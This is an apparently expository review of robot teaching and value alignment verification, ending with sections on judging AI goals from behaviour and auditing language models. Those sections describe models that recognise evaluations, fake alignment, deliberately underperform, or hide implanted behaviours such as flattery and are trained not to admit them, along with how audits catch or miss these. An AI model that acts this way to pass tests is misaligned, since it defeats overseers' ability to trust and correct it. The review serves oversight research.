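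In one grid with two valuable areas, a simulated expert went straight to the more valuable one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both. Over 500 random reward functions, with three or ten features, robots that learned from the teacher had significantly less regret than robots that learned from the expert. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between reward functions with the same best route.

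The game always has a best pair of strategies that depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief, so the human's best action can change when that belief changes. In the model, she can work out the belief because she knows the robot's prior and sees everything it sees. A real teacher rarely knows what the robot believed at first or how it learns, so she needs another way to find out what it believes now.

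### Showing, doing and misreading people

People change their behaviour when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2016, reports two experiments on this difference. In the second, 60 people on Mechanical Turk moved through small grids to a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point.

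Some participants only had to do the task. The researchers told the others that another person would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would also earn a bonus for that person's points. Those who were teaching were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly. The loops earned no points in their own grid, but they showed an observer which tiles were safe. Standard IRL, which assumes that nobody is teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from ordinary performance. The participants thought they were teaching a person, though, and might teach a robot differently.

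A robot could learn still more if it knew that the person was trying to inform it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this into CIRL. Their human is *pedagogic*, meaning that she considers what the robot will infer from her actions, and their robot is *pragmatic*, meaning that it interprets her actions with this in mind. The probability that she chooses action a_H is proportional to

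exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

where b is the robot's belief, β is how reliably she chooses good actions, and Q is the total reward the team can expect after the two actions. Q depends on how the robot will interpret her action, and the robot's interpretation depends on the probabilities that Q produces. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for a set of values that is consistent with itself, working backwards from the end of the task.

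In their cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup. A robot running standard IRL sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants, because it assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe.

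With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human (β = 5), the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), these rates fell to 29% and 24%. The simulated humans behaved exactly as the model assumed. There can also be more than one workable convention for communicating, as long as both sides expect the same one. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or to ask for a red one.

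A robot that expects to be taught can draw the wrong conclusion from someone who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either, while someone who is teaching will walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. If the robot starts out thinking both rules equally likely, then sees a person use the pavement and assumes she isn't teaching, it becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. If it wrongly assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain, even though grass may be allowed and she may have chosen the pavement at random.

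The opposite mistake is safer. Milli and Dragan call a robot *literal* if it assumes that people aren't teaching, and prove that the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot is literal.
3. The person doesn't teach and the robot is literal.
4. The person doesn't teach and the robot expects teaching.

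The first combination is at least as good as the second because its robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because, by assumption, teaching doesn't make a literal robot's results worse. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot responds as well as possible to someone who isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from the 60 participants. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were teaching, the robot that expected it did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the literal one, even though the original researchers had fitted its model of teaching to these same demonstrations.

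Part of the explanation seems to be that people vary in how much they teach, but estimating this separately for each person didn't help. Milli and Dragan also found that one model can predict people's actions better than another and still lead to worse inferences about their rewards. The 97% success rate in the cooking simulation is therefore a poor guide to how well a pragmatic robot would do with real people. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of building in stronger assumptions about how people teach.

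### A robot that shows what it expects next

One way to help the teacher is to let her see the robot's guesses during the lesson. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had a robot indicate what it expected the teacher to do next. Its prediction is the action a that maximises

Σ P(a | s, θ) b(θ)

where the sum is over candidate weights θ and b(θ) is the robot's belief in each. When the teacher picks up an object to put away, the robot indicates the bin where it thinks the object belongs. It moves faster when it is more confident. The teacher doesn't have to stop and test the robot, and she still decides what to teach.

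In the first study, 87 people on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. People taught one lesson without feedback, then a second in which the character moved towards the bin it expected and announced its guess before the object went into the correct bin. Some learners began with no preference between sorting rules, some with a strong bias towards the closest bin, and some couldn't take shape into account.

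| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect of feedback on the teacher's estimate of its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No significant difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Biased towards the closest bin | Better | No significant difference |
| Unable to use shape | Worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

Feedback exposed a mistake in the biased learner that people could correct, and they responded by demonstrating more objects from the outer ring. They did the same for the learner that couldn't use shape, and gave it more examples in total, until they realised that it would never learn the rule. Its performance fell, probably because the extra examples contradicted the only kind of rule it could represent. Feedback still gave these teachers a more accurate idea of what the learner could do.

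People always received feedback in the second lesson, because seeing it first would have taught them how the learner worked. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement with the biased learner, but not why the learner without shape did worse. The main test of performance also overstates the amount of evidence. Huang and colleagues report it as F(2, 1925), but 87 people who each taught twice can produce only 174 final scores. The analysis seems to have counted the steps within each lesson as separate observations.

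The second study used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and tested only the biased starting belief. As each of 17 students picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin it expected them to use. The researchers didn't explain this, to see whether people would understand it on their own. Nine did, but the other eight thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from.

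For the nine who understood, feedback improved the robot's learning (p = .01), and they demonstrated more objects from the outer ring (p < .02). They also judged more accurately how well it had learned the inner-ring rule (p = .0035). The other eight showed none of these improvements, but they also found it easier to tell what the robot knew (p = .049) and when to stop teaching (p = .036). A robot's movements can apparently make people feel better informed even when they have misread the movements.

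Hardly anyone noticed that the speed of the PR2's head reflected its confidence. Varying the virtual character's speed hadn't significantly improved teaching either. This is a limitation because a teacher needs to know how sure a robot is as well as what it would do. In the coffee example, a robot that was certain the laptop didn't matter would take the same route as one that thought there was a 50% chance it did, but the certain robot would need much stronger evidence to change its mind.

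### Naming the problem or letting people see it

Merker and colleagues compared showing a robot's current behaviour with saying what it was unsure of. Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Someone who is carefully keeping a cup upright will produce similar angles every time, while the distance to a laptop she isn't thinking about will vary. The method models the probability of a trajectory τ as proportional to

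exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with a separate βᵢ for the attention the teacher pays to each feature. If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about the weight θᵢ. The method estimates which features the teacher has neglected by using simulations of how much each feature varies when a teacher attends to it and when she doesn't. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations.

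In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways, and every participant experienced all three:

- **No guidance.** It asked the person to show it how to move the mug.
- **Behaviour.** It first carried out a trajectory based on the reward function it had learned so far.
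- **Explanation.** It said which feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that.

For each way of asking, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that needed to learn about people and three for one that needed to learn about the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, learned a new reward function, and measured how well the trajectories it preferred scored under the true reward function. They expressed the change as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

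| How the robot asked | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Behaviour | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

Explanation did significantly better than showing people the robot's behaviour or giving them no guidance (p < .001 for both). The other two conditions were almost indistinguishable (p = .966), and in both, the new demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

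However, the three rows also differ in how the algorithm used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that people had attended mainly to the named feature, so it used the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the rest. In the other two conditions, it treated all demonstrations alike because it had no information about what people had tried to correct. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting, the change after an explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183), although explanation still did slightly better.

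The explanation therefore helped mainly by identifying which part of each demonstration the algorithm could rely on. It also changed how people demonstrated the task. On average they kept the mug hardly any further from the named object than they did without guidance, but they became much less consistent about the other features, so treating their demonstrations as careful in every respect would mislead the robot. The explanation was also ambiguous. When people were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as they could.

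This comparison put behaviour at a disadvantage. The robot performed a trajectory that its current reward function favoured, and Merker and colleagues don't describe choosing a starting point, destination or route that would make the error obvious. A fairer test would compare an explanation with a trajectory chosen to expose the mistake, such as one where the robot could easily have gone round the laptop but didn't.

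The explanation, however, named the right feature every time because the researchers had supplied it. In practice, a robot could name the wrong one, which would direct the teacher's attention to the wrong place, and then give her demonstrations the wrong weights. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from showing behaviour.

Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. Some liked having a concrete trajectory to correct, while others liked knowing exactly what to work on. The robot could combine the two methods by passing close to the laptop and then saying that it is unsure whether this matters.

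### Questions, signals and several teachers

A robot can also reveal uncertainty by showing two trajectories and asking which is better. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot learning to assemble a chair. In both trajectories, the robot reaches for the chair leg in the same way, but it then carries the leg to different places. The person can infer that the robot has learned how to pick up the leg but not where to put it, which she couldn't have inferred from a single trajectory. The review calls this *implicit* communication, because she learns about the robot from its behaviour. In *explicit* communication, the robot turns what it has learned into a separate signal, such as highlighted regions on a screen. Designers can also use sound or touch. Someone wearing a robotic leg brace that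 is adapting to her preferred walk can feel the changes directly.

A teacher may already know what these signals show about the robot. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, released in August 2026 ahead of the conference, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) had the robot take into account what its teacher thought it knew. In their example, a family teaches a robot to lay the table. One person teaches it about the cutlery on Monday, and another teaches it about the mug on Thursday. When the first person returns, she wastes time on the mug because she doesn't know the robot has already learned about it.

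Mirenzi and Admoni measure this gap, which they call *drift*, in bits:

D = log₂(size of R_T / size of R)

R is the set of reward weights that the robot still considers possible, and R_T is the set that the teacher thinks the robot still considers possible. If the teacher thinks that half of the original possibilities remain but only an eighth do, the drift between the two sets is 2 bits. The robot can reduce the drift with an *understanding statement*, which shows two arrangements and marks the one the robot believes is better. The robot chooses a statement that is consistent with its own belief and rules out as many as possible of the weights that the teacher wrongly thinks the robot still considers. A simpler robot would summarise its average belief regardless of what the teacher already knew.

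In simulations, the teachers also taught by comparing pairs. Teachers who always knew the robot's belief needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a fixed standard, half as many as when the robot chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught, they needed about 1.1 rounds per feature. This fell to about 0.95 when the robot made statements chosen to correct the teacher. With 20 or more features, statements of the robot's average belief helped no more than saying nothing.

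The human study was less decisive. On a simulated table, 101 people taught a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final weights were closest to the true ones when its statements corrected the participant's view of what it had learned. The improvement was statistically significant but small. Measured in standard deviations of the within-participant differences, the average gain was 0.30 over silence (p = .006) and 0.24 over statements of the robot's average belief (p = .018).

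Those final weights also reflect what the co-teacher taught, so a better measure of whether the statements helped people teach is the reduction in regret during their own turns. By that measure, the corrective statements did significantly better than silence (p = .038) but not significantly better than average-belief statements (p = .476). Participants also had to put each statement into their own words before they could continue, and people at home might not give a robot that much attention.

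## Judging an AI system's goals from its behaviour

A person responsible for an AI system may watch it behave well in a series of tests and conclude that its goals are acceptable. That conclusion relies on four premises:

1. The behaviour comes from an objective that will stay the same after the tests.
2. The objectives that the observer considers include the system's real one.
3. The tests are representative of the situations the system will meet later.
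4. The observer interprets the behaviour correctly.

Earlier examples show how each can fail. Further training changed what Brown and Young's agents went for. The observer who had not considered shade became 95% sure of the wrong penalty for mud. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the far end. Some people who watched the simulated car cut in seemed to expect it to do so every time.

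The premises also depend on one another, because the hypotheses an observer considers affect which tests they think to run. An observer who hasn't considered shade, for example, has no reason to compare mud in the sun with mud in the shade.

### When nobody can state the objective

Huang and colleagues' teaching method avoids most of these problems by assuming that the robot's weights are fixed and known. If a system has learned its objective, its developers can still run it to see what it does in each environment. But they can't score a lesson by the observer's belief in the true weights, because they don't know those weights.

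Developers might mistakenly choose examples using the objective they intended rather than the one the robot learned. Suppose they wanted a delivery robot that loses 3 points for mud, but training produced one that loses 1 for mud and 2 for shade. An algorithm that looks for examples to support the intended objective will choose mud in the shade, where the two robots behave alike, and leave out mud in the sun, which would reveal the difference.

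A tester can learn more from environments where the plausible objectives would lead to different behaviour, and doesn't need to decide in advance which objective is right. The mud in the sun is a good test if the tester suspects that shade matters. Scenes drawn at random from real use also help, because they may expose a feature that nobody suspected. Whoever chooses the scenes shouldn't benefit if the system passes, which is a reason not to leave the choice to the developer alone, and a stronger reason not to leave it to the system.

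### A driving test for values

Checking whether a robot's objective agrees with a person's can be much easier than working out what the robot's objective is. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest test that could do this, which they compare to a driving test. They call a robot *ε-value aligned* in an environment if, for every state s,

V*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε

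V*(s) is the most reward that any policy could earn from state s, and V′(s) is what the robot's policy would earn, both according to the person's reward function. The robot is aligned to within ε if its regret, V*(s) − V′(s), is at most ε in every state. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

The delivery robot shows how a short test can work. The person wants a robot that loses 3 points for mud and 1 for each step. The robot's own penalties are m for mud and s for a step. It passes if it prefers the two-step detour in A and the mud in B, where the detour takes four extra steps:

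m > 2s and m < 4s

Any robot that satisfies both inequalities will take the route the person wants in A and in B, whatever its exact penalties are. A tie counts as a failure, because a robot with no preference between two routes might take the wrong one. This rule also excludes a robot whose rewards are all zero.

Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient test for exact alignment exists if the robot is rational, its reward is a weighted sum of features, and the person's reward function uses the same features. The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask for:

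| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed with k features |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| The robot's reward in particular states | At most k |
| The future reward the robot expects | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| Which of two trajectories the robot prefers | Grows only logarithmically with the precision required |

In one grid, a robot has to reach a green square worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each white square it crosses and 50 for each blue square, which represents water. Two comparisons are enough to verify that any rational robot is aligned in this grid. The first checks that the robot would rather finish than wander over more white squares, and the second checks that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. A robot that passes such a test is certain to be aligned, but the proof does not rule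 out that some aligned robots fail.

The certificate is valid only for the environment the test covers. A robot with m = 2.2 and s = 1 passes the mud test. If it comes to two mud squares in a row with a five-step detour, it will cross, because it loses 4.4 points by crossing and 5 by going round. The person would have wanted the detour, since under their penalties crossing loses 6 points.

Two environments can be enough to verify that a robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and the same reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. The tester has to be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it. The gambles that Amin and Singh used to measure rewards show why two could be enough. Suppose the person values a state at 0.6, on a scale from the worst state (0) to the best (1). The first environment lets the robot either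 stay in that state or take a gamble with a 59% chance of the best state and a 41% chance of the worst. The second raises the chance of the best state to 61%. A robot that agrees with the person will stay in the first and gamble in the second, which shows that it values the state at between 0.59 and 0.61. Each environment can offer such a choice in every state at once. Measuring unknown rewards takes more rounds because the experimenter has to search for the right odds, which this tester already knows.

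The match has to be close because small differences in reward add up. If two reward functions differ by at most δ in each state, the robot may overestimate the value of its own policy by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and underestimate the value of the person's preferred policy by the same amount. Brown and colleagues therefore require δ to be no more than ε(1 − γ)/2, where ε is the acceptable loss. With γ = 0.9 and an acceptable loss of 1 point, the rewards must agree to within 0.05 in every state.

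The results are much weaker when the tester can only watch the robot. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester assumes nothing about how the robot chooses. A robot that picks at random between a right and a wrong route has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing correctly five times in a row, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so ten times. The chance keeps falling but never reaches zero. A tester can still gain confidence this way, as long as the robot's choices are random from one trial to the next.

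For these robots, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states in which to check the robot's action. Critical states led to long tests with many redundant questions. States taken from Brown and Niekum's set-cover demonstrations gave shorter tests and nearly perfect accuracy on random grids. Selecting one state for each inequality gave even shorter tests, but these passed more misaligned robots than the set-cover tests did.

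They also used a person's preferences between drives to build tests for a simulated car, so the person didn't have to write down a reward function. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every car correctly, and one of those needed only six questions. An initial pilot with preferences from real people produced a test that was 72% accurate, which is encouraging for a first attempt but not accurate enough to certify a car.

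The assumption of linear rewards is the least restrictive, because the features can include ones that a neural network has learned. The assumption of shared features is more restrictive. A robot that loses 3 points for mud, 1 for steps and 5 for shade will pass both questions about mud in the sun, but take long detours to avoid shade. Brown and colleagues suggest that robots could detect when their features fail to explain what a person does and ask about the missing ones. They also expect an approximate set of features to be useful.

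Rationality allows a few answers to predict behaviour elsewhere. Without it, a robot might say it prefers the detour and still drive through the mud. The proofs also assume that the robot's answers reflect its reward function, so they don't cover a system that works out which answers the examiner wants.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a bad objective. If the system would behave well in a test whether its objective was good or bad, then its good behaviour in the test leaves that probability at 10%.

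Now suppose a system with a bad objective would slip in half of all tests, independently each time, while one with a good objective never would. The bad system has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five tests without a slip. The overseer's new probability is

(0.1 × 1/32) / (0.1 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.35%

Passing five tests is then very good evidence that the system is not a bad one. But it is no evidence if a bad system would misbehave only when it detects no sign of being observed, because that system would pass every observed test. Many cases fall between these two, with the system recognising most tests but not all.

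| What a system with a bad objective does | Probability of a bad objective after 5 clean tests | After 50 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in half of all tests | 0.35% | Practically zero |
| Recognises 90% of tests, and slips in half of the rest | 7.9% | 0.85% |
| Recognises every test | 10% | 10% |

The overseer would need 68 clean tests to reach 0.35% in the middle case, and nearly 700 if the system recognised 99% of tests. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use can therefore help more than running more tests.

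In practice the overseer won't know which row applies. If one in five systems with bad objectives recognises every test and the others fail each test half the time, five clean tests reduce the probability that the system has a bad objective to 2.4%. More tests can't bring it below 2.2%, because almost all the remaining probability comes from systems that recognise every test and so pass it.

The estimate also depends on whether the tests are independent and honestly reported. If the five tests are so similar that a system which passes one will pass them all, they count as a single test, and the probability of a bad objective falls only to 5.3%. If a developer runs ten tests and shows the overseer only five clean results, a system that fails half the time has a 62% chance of producing enough of them. An overseer who knows about the selection should still put the probability of a bad objective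 at about 6.5%, and one who doesn't know will be far too confident that the objective is good.

Whether an AI system can tell that it is being tested is a practical concern with language models, which generate text and increasingly act through software. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier research models that recognise evaluations, pretend to share their trainers' aims, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Researchers often create such models to study them, so the examples show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

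If an overseer could watch a system all the time, the system might behave well whatever its objective was. That would justify continuing to watch it, but would not be evidence that the system behaves well unwatched.

### What people conclude from a model's answers

Even a representative set of tests can mislead someone who generalises badly from it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people judge what a language model can do. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, with questions from 79 tasks.

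For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected of the answer to the other. When it did, a small language model could predict many of the changes from the text of the questions, so people seem to share a sense of which abilities go together.

A model that can do one task may fail at another that people expect it to manage. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. If people use the first only for arithmetic, it never makes a mistake. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer everything that the first can. In the researchers' analysis of real models, when mistakes had serious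 consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because short interactions had made people overconfident in the models.

People also consider how hard a task looks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had made a mistake on an easy task than on a hard one. The 2026 paper tested whether mistakes on easy tasks would also make people use a system less. Judging a system more harshly for easy mistakes is sensible if the same tasks are difficult for the system and for people, but the calculus example shows how it could lead people to the wrong conclusion.

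This research is about ability, and people may generalise differently about goals. Ability and goals are hard to separate, though, because when a system doesn't do something harmful, the reason may be only that it can't. If people generalise about goals in the same way, someone who sees a model refuse to tell a small lie may expect it to be honest when much more is at stake, even if they have never seen it in such a situation.

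### Recovering a language model's training objective

Algorithms can compare far more of a model's answers than a person could read, and several researchers have tried inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on language models. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models to produce less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from examples of text. They used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, although here an automatic measure of toxicity replaced human judgements. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of each text, and adjusted the weights until non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text.

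The recovered reward functions classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers also used these functions to train new models. For the smaller model, the original training cut the measured probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the recovered reward function cut it to 6.2%.

The larger model's results are harder to interpret. Its original training reduced toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward function recovered for it was the more accurate of the two. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted the reward functions to equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, so some of the accuracy may reflect how they sorted the examples rather than what training did to the model. They also already knew that the objective concerned toxicity, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method would discover an objective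 that nobody suspected.

Identifiability was a problem here too. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these performed similarly well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. They see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits them, but it is a drawback for an overseer who wants to know which version describes the model.

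The follow-up by Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. For each prompt, it compares a response from the trained model with one from the model before training. If Δφ is the difference between their features, the probability that the trained model's response is the preferred one is

1 / (1 + exp(−αθᵀΔφ))

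This is the exponential rule from the mud example applied to two options, where α sets how reliable the preference is. The method processes the comparisons in five rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the prior for the next.

The inferred reward scored the trained model's response higher in 75% of pairs for a model with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and in 77% for one with 8 billion. On a second task, where the training objective was helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models. The inferred reward is therefore a useful signal, but it failed to favour the trained model's response in roughly a quarter of the pairs.

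Bou and colleagues also report that five rounds left far fewer plausible reward functions than a single round did, though the two procedures were about equally accurate. This extra certainty calls for caution, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. If both procedures used the same comparisons, the difference must come from the approximation that makes the calculation manageable, rather than from the model's behaviour.

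A more practical use of the distribution is to flag text for which the inferred reward is unreliable. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. They measured how often each detection method ranked a randomly chosen affected response above an unaffected one, so guessing would score 50%. A toxicity classifier scored 55 to 58%, while ranking by uncertainty about the reward scored 86 to 88%.

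They also found an almost perfect correlation (r = .989) between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data, and concluded that the method can detect when its reward function can't be trusted. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the uncertainty would grow with distance even if the inferred objective were wrong. With this kind of reward function, the uncertainty is the sum of σᵢ²φᵢ² over all features, where φᵢ is a feature's value and σᵢ² is the uncertainty about its weight. The features are scaled so that typical text has values near zero, so the sum grows as text becomes less typical.

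After training on the reward function inferred in the first round, the original model produced broken fragments of text, which avoided toxic words by hardly saying anything. After training on functions from later rounds, it produced fluent text with about as little toxicity as it did with the true reward. A reward function can fit the observed comparisons and still give very bad results when a system optimises it, and training a model on it can expose the problem. This check requires a version of the true objective for comparison, which someone overseeing a system with unknown goals doesn't have.

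### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, ordinary access to models' responses was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

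AuditBench makes such audits repeatable by using an AI auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that only appears to solve a problem. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to admit to it, using one of two methods. These combinations produced 56 models. The auditor questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

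| What the auditor could use besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that fix the start of the model's response | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

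A second AI model wrote the prompts for the three most successful tools. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no more effective than ordinary conversation, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

The choice of test can strongly affect whether an auditor finds a behaviour. In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor using ordinary conversation rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim that affiliation. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the models with the weaker training against admissions.

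The auditor also misread evidence it already had. Summaries of one model's conversations directly described its real behaviour, which was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which gave the auditor false leads.

These success rates give a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the probability that a system has a hidden bad behaviour. Suppose again that this probability starts at 10% and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit finds such behaviour 35.5% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 6.7%, or to 4.5% with the best tool. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22%, so a clean result would lower the probability only to 8%.

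Real audits could be more or less successful than this. More capable auditors may do better, and developers can spend much longer on one system. But every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since in a real audit someone would have to find out which was right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Even an auditor that finds a behaviour may not have found the objective behind it, since a model that flatters people might do so out of habit or as a means to something else.

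### What other evidence adds

Critics of oversight by observation can still use behaviour if they combine it with other evidence. The most direct addition is to inspect the model's internals, which could in principle catch a system that passes every observed test. In an invented example, an internal check raises an alarm for 60% of systems with bad objectives and 5% of those with good ones. If the initial probability of a bad objective is 10%, an alarm raises it to 57% and a clean result lowers it to 4.5%. Tests that the system recognised would have left it at 10%, however many were run.

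AuditBench suggests that evidence from inside a model can also help an auditor decide what to test. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With conversation alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. The tool showed activity related to regulation and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about those. With a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language, the auditor succeeded in 14. It did about as well on this model with prompting tools, succeeding in 15.

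How much internal tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. With the stronger training, internal tools made the auditor slightly less successful than conversation alone. Someone would therefore have to measure real values for the 60% and 5% in the invented example, using systems similar to the one in question. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which of them future systems will resemble.

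Developers can also look for evidence of a model's goals in its training records. A developer who searched the training conversations for people treated unusually well might have found the Anthropic researchers without questioning the model. Records show what the training encouraged, which may differ from the goal the system learned. CoinRun's designers knew exactly what they had rewarded and still got an agent that ran past the coin.
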